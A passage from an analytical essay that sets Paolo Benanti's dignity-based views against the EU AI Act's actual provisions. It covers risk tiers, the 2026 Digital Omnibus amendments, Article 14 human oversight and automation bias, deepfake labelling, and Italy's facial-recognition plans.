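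This is a problem for the dignity argument in particular. If dignity is a threshold, a company that treats people as less than persons has crossed it, and the violation can't be an acceptable residual risk. The Act's bans fit Benanti's argument well, but the rules for high-risk systems, which make up much more of the Act, fit it less easily because they treat risk as a matter of degree.

A possible reply, based on his texts, is that the appeal to dignity could explain the bans and the highway code could explain the rules for permitted uses, where some accidents will happen and the aim is to reduce them. In *La Stampa* he distinguished danger from risk in a similar way. Petrol is dangerous, he argued, but people handle it every day with protective devices, so what matters is how a society introduces and monitors a powerful technology. He did not apply this distinction to the Act, but it would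 make his position consistent.

He also saw no conflict between protecting consumers and protecting persons. In his spring 2024 talk to journalists, Benanti said that the Act puts the "citizen-consumer" at the centre, as the GDPR had done. He noted that the GDPR's protection had grown with technology. The way a person breathes did not count as personal data when the law came out, but it does now that it can identify someone. The legal scholar Giovanni De Gregorio made a related point when he told Ruffilli that the Act began as regulation of risky products and services and became a law that also protects rights.

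None of this justifies letting companies assess themselves. One of Benanti's road examples was the driving licence, which drivers cannot issue to themselves, and he had already asked for independent certification in the SIR interview. On this point his views are closer to Smuha and Yeung's than his praise for the Act suggests.

### Risk and value

Business critics think the Act is too demanding, and they were still saying so when it became generally applicable in August 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore's *L'Europa, le regole e la corsa frenata all'innovazione tech* (2026) argued that the Act is built around managing risk rather than creating value. A few days earlier, Feleppa (2026), in *AI Act, Epifani*, interviewed Stefano Epifani, president of Italy's Foundation for Digital Sustainability. Epifani approved of the safeguards on transparency and high-risk systems but complained that Brussels produces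 too many rules and too little investment.

Benanti would probably agree that the Act manages risk, since he told the journalists that it was the wrong tool for regulating industry. He blamed Europe's industrial lag on a lack of computing power, and said that European universities produce plenty of talent. The United States controls the necessary chips, and even those made in Taiwan depend on patents from the American company Nvidia. A chip factory requires an industrial base that Europe does not have. If he is right, a looser AI Act would do little to close the gap. Epifani's complaint about investment is compatible with this diagnosis.

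He would also dispute what counts as value. Speaking to Vatican media a few days after the December deal, he distinguished innovation, the ability to do something more efficiently or powerfully, from development, which turns innovation towards the common good. An atomic bomb is more advanced than a pistol, but that does not make it morally better.

The Fondazione Luigi Einaudi (2025), an Italian think tank, raised a harder objection, arguing that it is misleading to set fundamental rights against business interests. Business interests will lose whenever they seem to threaten dignity, but people also have personal rights that count in favour of innovation. If a program that detects tumours reaches hospitals a year late, patients are harmed as well as the company. Benanti's "so be it" about late products leaves out those patients.

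Some lawyers add that parts of the Act are not truly risk-based, because such a law ought to weigh harms against benefits. EU rules on medical devices let a manufacturer show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, but the AI Act has no clear equivalent. It leaves open whether a hospital may choose a very accurate diagnostic program that nobody can explain over a less accurate one that doctors can follow. These lawyers also say that legislators chose the high-risk uses by political bargaining and published little evidence for their choices. The list can cover a harmless program that finds duplicate job applications, unless its maker documents why it should be exempt. The Act can also impose the same duties for a simple program that follows fixed rules as for a far less predictable one that learns from data.

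Benanti's dignity argument answers part of this criticism. If a practice falls below the threshold, its benefits should not count, so a ban does not require weighing them. But his highway code analogy supports the critics on the uses that the Act permits. A motorway speed limit of 20 kilometres an hour would save many lives, but governments set higher limits because people also need to get where they are going.

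## Human oversight, enforcement and revision, from mid-2024

Benanti said the most about how rules for AI should change over time in his interview with Heuer, which the consultancy Roland Berger published in its magazine *Think:Act* in February 2025. The interview took place earlier and may have predated the final Act. The magazine gives Pope Francis's age at the time as 86, which would date the interview before he turned 87 in December 2023, but Benanti quotes a papal message for May 2024.

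Heuer asked how long legislators had to put guardrails in place. Benanti replied that rules can also come too fast, before anyone understands the technology or it has had time to develop. He cited the GDPR, whose slow passage "turned out to be an advantage" because the EU ended up protecting all data that could be tied to a person, instead of a fixed list. He thought the AI Act was taking a similar approach, since it leaves industrial uses alone and concentrates on human rights.

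### Criteria and lists

The GDPR works roughly as he describes, but its broad definition of personal data came from the EU's 1995 data protection directive, not from the GDPR's slow passage. The AI Act is a better example of useful delay. If legislators had finished it in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, it would probably have had no chapter on general-purpose models.

The AI Act defines AI systems broadly, but its heaviest rules apply mainly to the practices listed in Article 5 and the uses listed in Annex III, so it is a poor example of a law without lists. Annex III covers software that prices life or health insurance for individuals, but not software that prices car insurance, however unfair its results.

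Benanti did not mention that lists help companies know beforehand whether the law bans their products, which matters when they risk heavy fines. A ban on "AI that violates dignity" would leave them unsure. But somebody has to keep the lists current. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must review both lists every year. The Commission can itself add a use to Annex III if the use falls within an area already there, such as employment, and is at least as risky as the existing entries. The addition takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Adding a new area or a new ban requires an amending law.

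The Digital Omnibus, whose official text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), soon added the first new bans to the Act. It prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the preamble in the European Parliament and Council's *Omnibus digitale sull'IA* (2026), the spread of such systems since the Act's adoption made it necessary to amend Article 5.

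This supports another point Benanti made to Heuer, that regulation is always a compromise and, like the technology, temporary, so it needs adjusting. It gives less support to his claim about broad criteria. "Nudification" apps violated dignity from the start, and a criterion as open as the GDPR's might have covered them without a new law.

### Enforcement

Benanti also called enforceability "the real problem", but he was talking about global rules, not the AI Act. Heuer had asked whether the world needed global bodies or something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Benanti doubted that the treaty really works, though he thought something was better than nothing. He said there is no global police force and that the UN advisory body had found no solution. Its members could draft ideal rules for the world, but every country would keep its autonomy, and markets and money have power of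 their own.

The EU has more enforcement powers than the UN. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI, powers to enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and demand access to its AI systems. The Office can also impose fines, and daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, including those that police forces, border agencies, courts and banks use.

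Many of these national authorities were not ready in time. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council (2026) give this and the late arrival of technical standards as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Enforceability was therefore a problem inside the EU too, though for administrative reasons that Benanti had not discussed.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 is the part of the Act closest to Benanti's demand that people keep control of decisions about people. It concerns the person who oversees a high-risk system, for example a recruiter who works with a CV-sorting program. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must reach the deployer in a form that lets this person:

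- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

The provider must make this possible, either by building the means into the system or by specifying measures for the deployer to take. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers have some room to decide how much control a system needs.

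Automation bias can make this duty ineffective without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a recruiter has to check 200 applications that a program has already sorted, and the program is wrong about eight of them. At ten minutes each, reading them all properly would take more than 33 hours, and the employer bought the program to save that time. The recruiter soon learns that the program is nearly always right, and that agreeing with it is quick while overriding it requires a justification. After a few weeks, the recruiter approves the list without really checking it. The program then makes the decisions in practice, even though a person takes part in each one and can override it.

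The Act's specific remedy is awareness, but knowing about a bias does not remove it. A provider might try to comply by adding an on-screen warning and a page in the manual. The deployer largely controls the causes, because it sets the workload and decides how much time staff may spend disputing the machine's output. "Support" in Article 26 could include enough time to do the job, but the Act does not say so.

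The Omnibus also weakened a related duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to "take measures to support" that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need training under Article 26. But Benanti told Agasso that citizens need education in how to use AI, so he has some reason to regret the change.

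Article 14 has a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### The human in the loop and the doubting machine

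Benanti is not known to have commented on Article 14. He asks for a human in the loop, with a person involved in every decision. This is stricter than Article 14, which generally requires only that a person be able to step in. A high-risk system may therefore decide thousands of cases while someone watches a dashboard. Only the rule on biometric matches clearly requires a human in the loop in his sense. The GDPR fills part of the gap by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, whatever risk level the AI Act assigns to the system.

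Article 14 also covers only high-risk systems, so the program that prices car insurance does not need a human overseer. The Omnibus removed AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope and directed the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. For AI in other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission may limit the oversight duty where product law already protects people equally well. Legislators insisted that this must not lower the overall level of protection.

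Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the person overseeing a machine has to notice when something is wrong. The article leaves open whether the machine should stop by itself and ask a person when it is unsure, as Benanti proposes in his algor-ethics. In the recruiter's office, such a program might settle 180 applications and refer the 20 it was unsure about to the recruiter, who would need a little over three hours to read them properly. This would reduce automation bias more than an on-screen warning, because the recruiter would have time for the cases that most needed a person.

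It could also make the bias worse. If the program refers only its doubtful cases, the recruiter has a good excuse to ignore the other 180, which will include the program's confident mistakes. A sensible design would probably also refer a random sample of the confident decisions. The Act neither requires nor forbids any of this. A provider could use a doubting machine to help meet Article 14, but the article gives no guidance on how doubtful a case must be before it goes to a person.

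The Act goes further on equality. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Finding such a bias often requires the data that privacy law protects most strictly, such as ethnic origin or health. Under the Omnibus, providers may use these data if other data are not enough, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. Other companies may do the same under similar conditions, but are not required to look for bias. These rules set out a procedure for finding unfairness, but how much difference between groups is unfair remains a moral question. The rules have no counterpart to mercy, which Benanti also wanted in the machine.

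The new ban on intimate images comes closest to algor-ethics. If an image generator would otherwise readily produce such pictures, a company may sell it only with reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent them. The preamble gives examples of suitable measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. It uses the word "guardrail" for one of them. Legislators specified the required result and left the technique to engineers, which suits Benanti's view that AI needs both hard law and algor-ethics. This division of work is easier to achieve for a forbidden kind of picture than for a fair hiring decision, because people largely agree on what the machine must not do.

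### Labels for machine-made content

Benanti told Heuer that the major risk of AI comes from its power over language, because whoever can "hack" language can hack a culture's knowledge and beliefs. He said that modern learning keeps engineering and science in separate compartments, while an AI mixes everything together and gives an answer that people have to trust, as they once trusted an oracle. He also recalled the widely shared deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI, of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. The Italian commission that Benanti chairs deals with a similar danger to journalism.

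The Act addresses this in Article 50, on transparency. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the article covers AI that interacts directly with people, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes or texts on matters of public interest. Providers must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them. A common method is the watermark, a pattern hidden in an image's pixels or a text's choice of words. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), while providers of newer systems had to comply at once.

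An organisation that publishes a deepfake must also label it as artificial. AI-written text that informs the public needs a label too, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This exemption relies on a human in the loop, and a hurried newspaper editor can approve a text with as little scrutiny as the recruiter gives a list.

Paraphrasing a text or editing a picture can weaken its watermark. Il Sole 24 Ore's *From empathetic assistants to deepfakes* says that with so many exemptions and such new technology, the real challenge will be to verify who is human. Even a perfect watermark would show only that a machine had made something. It would have identified the picture of the pope in a puffer jacket as AI-generated, but it would not address Benanti's worry about false answers from chatbots, because their users already know they are talking to a machine.

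### August 2026

The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but most of its rules for decisions about people did not yet apply. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July, had postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14 on human oversight, to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products. In the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, presented the change as a step towards a more competitive Europe.

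A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin to apply stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that one earlier sale is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. A private employer could therefore buy a CV-sorting program in 2029 and use it without the human oversight required by Article 14, provided the program went on sale before December 2027 and its design has not changed significantly since. Regular updates will probably end many of these exemptions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

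On the day the transparency rules took effect, Benanti told the news agency LaPresse that Europe had responded to machines that can produce decisions about human beings (Carcano, 2026, *Ai Act da oggi in vigore*). He said it had established that every choice concerning a person must be assessed for risk and preserve that person's dignity. He called the Act a great legal device and a great "guardrail" for human dignity, which he described as the foundation of law in the EU and in states under the rule of law.

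This is consistent with his 2024 *Avvenire* article as an account of the Act's purpose, but it overstates what the law required that day. The Act has never required a risk assessment for every decision about a person, only for high-risk uses, and companies did not yet have to carry out even those assessments. The bans, the rules for general-purpose models and most of the transparency duties were in force, but the Act gave job applicants rejected by a program no more human oversight than it had a year earlier.

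Benanti is not known to have taken a position on the postponement, and his remarks to Heuer could support either side. He told Heuer that regulation needs adjusting and that haste has drawbacks, which could justify a delay while standards are unfinished. But he also said that people developing a car start by drafting the rules for driving it in public. That could count against a delay, because employers and banks are already using the systems that the high-risk rules will cover.

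He was more exacting about facial recognition, where the Act's ban already applied. On 31 July, *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (Magenta, 2026) reported an EU warning that Italy's plans to extend police use of the technology conflicted with the Act. The next day, *Riconoscimento facciale, padre Benanti* (LaPresse, 2026) published extracts from his interview with *La Stampa* on the draft decree. He said the decree took the risk of misuse seriously, since misuse has an author, a date and a trace, and the law can punish it. He was more worried that facial recognition would become normal, because "abuse has a remedy, habit does not". He did not want to give up the tool, but said it had to remain truly exceptional. He argued that a democratic state may watch someone for a reason but may not watch everyone in case a reason appears, because that would shift onto citizens a burden that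 belongs to the authorities.

The distinction is clear in law but harder to maintain with cameras. To find one suspect in a station, a live system has to compare the face of everyone who walks past, so it also monitors people the police have no reason to look for. Benanti's condition that the tool stay exceptional and the Act's requirement of prior authorisation both limit how often this happens, but how much they limit it depends on how readily the authorities grant approval. On 3 August, the governing majority in Italy's Chamber of Deputies backed the measure after the opposition had walked out, according to Feleppa's *AI Act, le opposizioni abbandonano l'Aula ma non basta* (2026).
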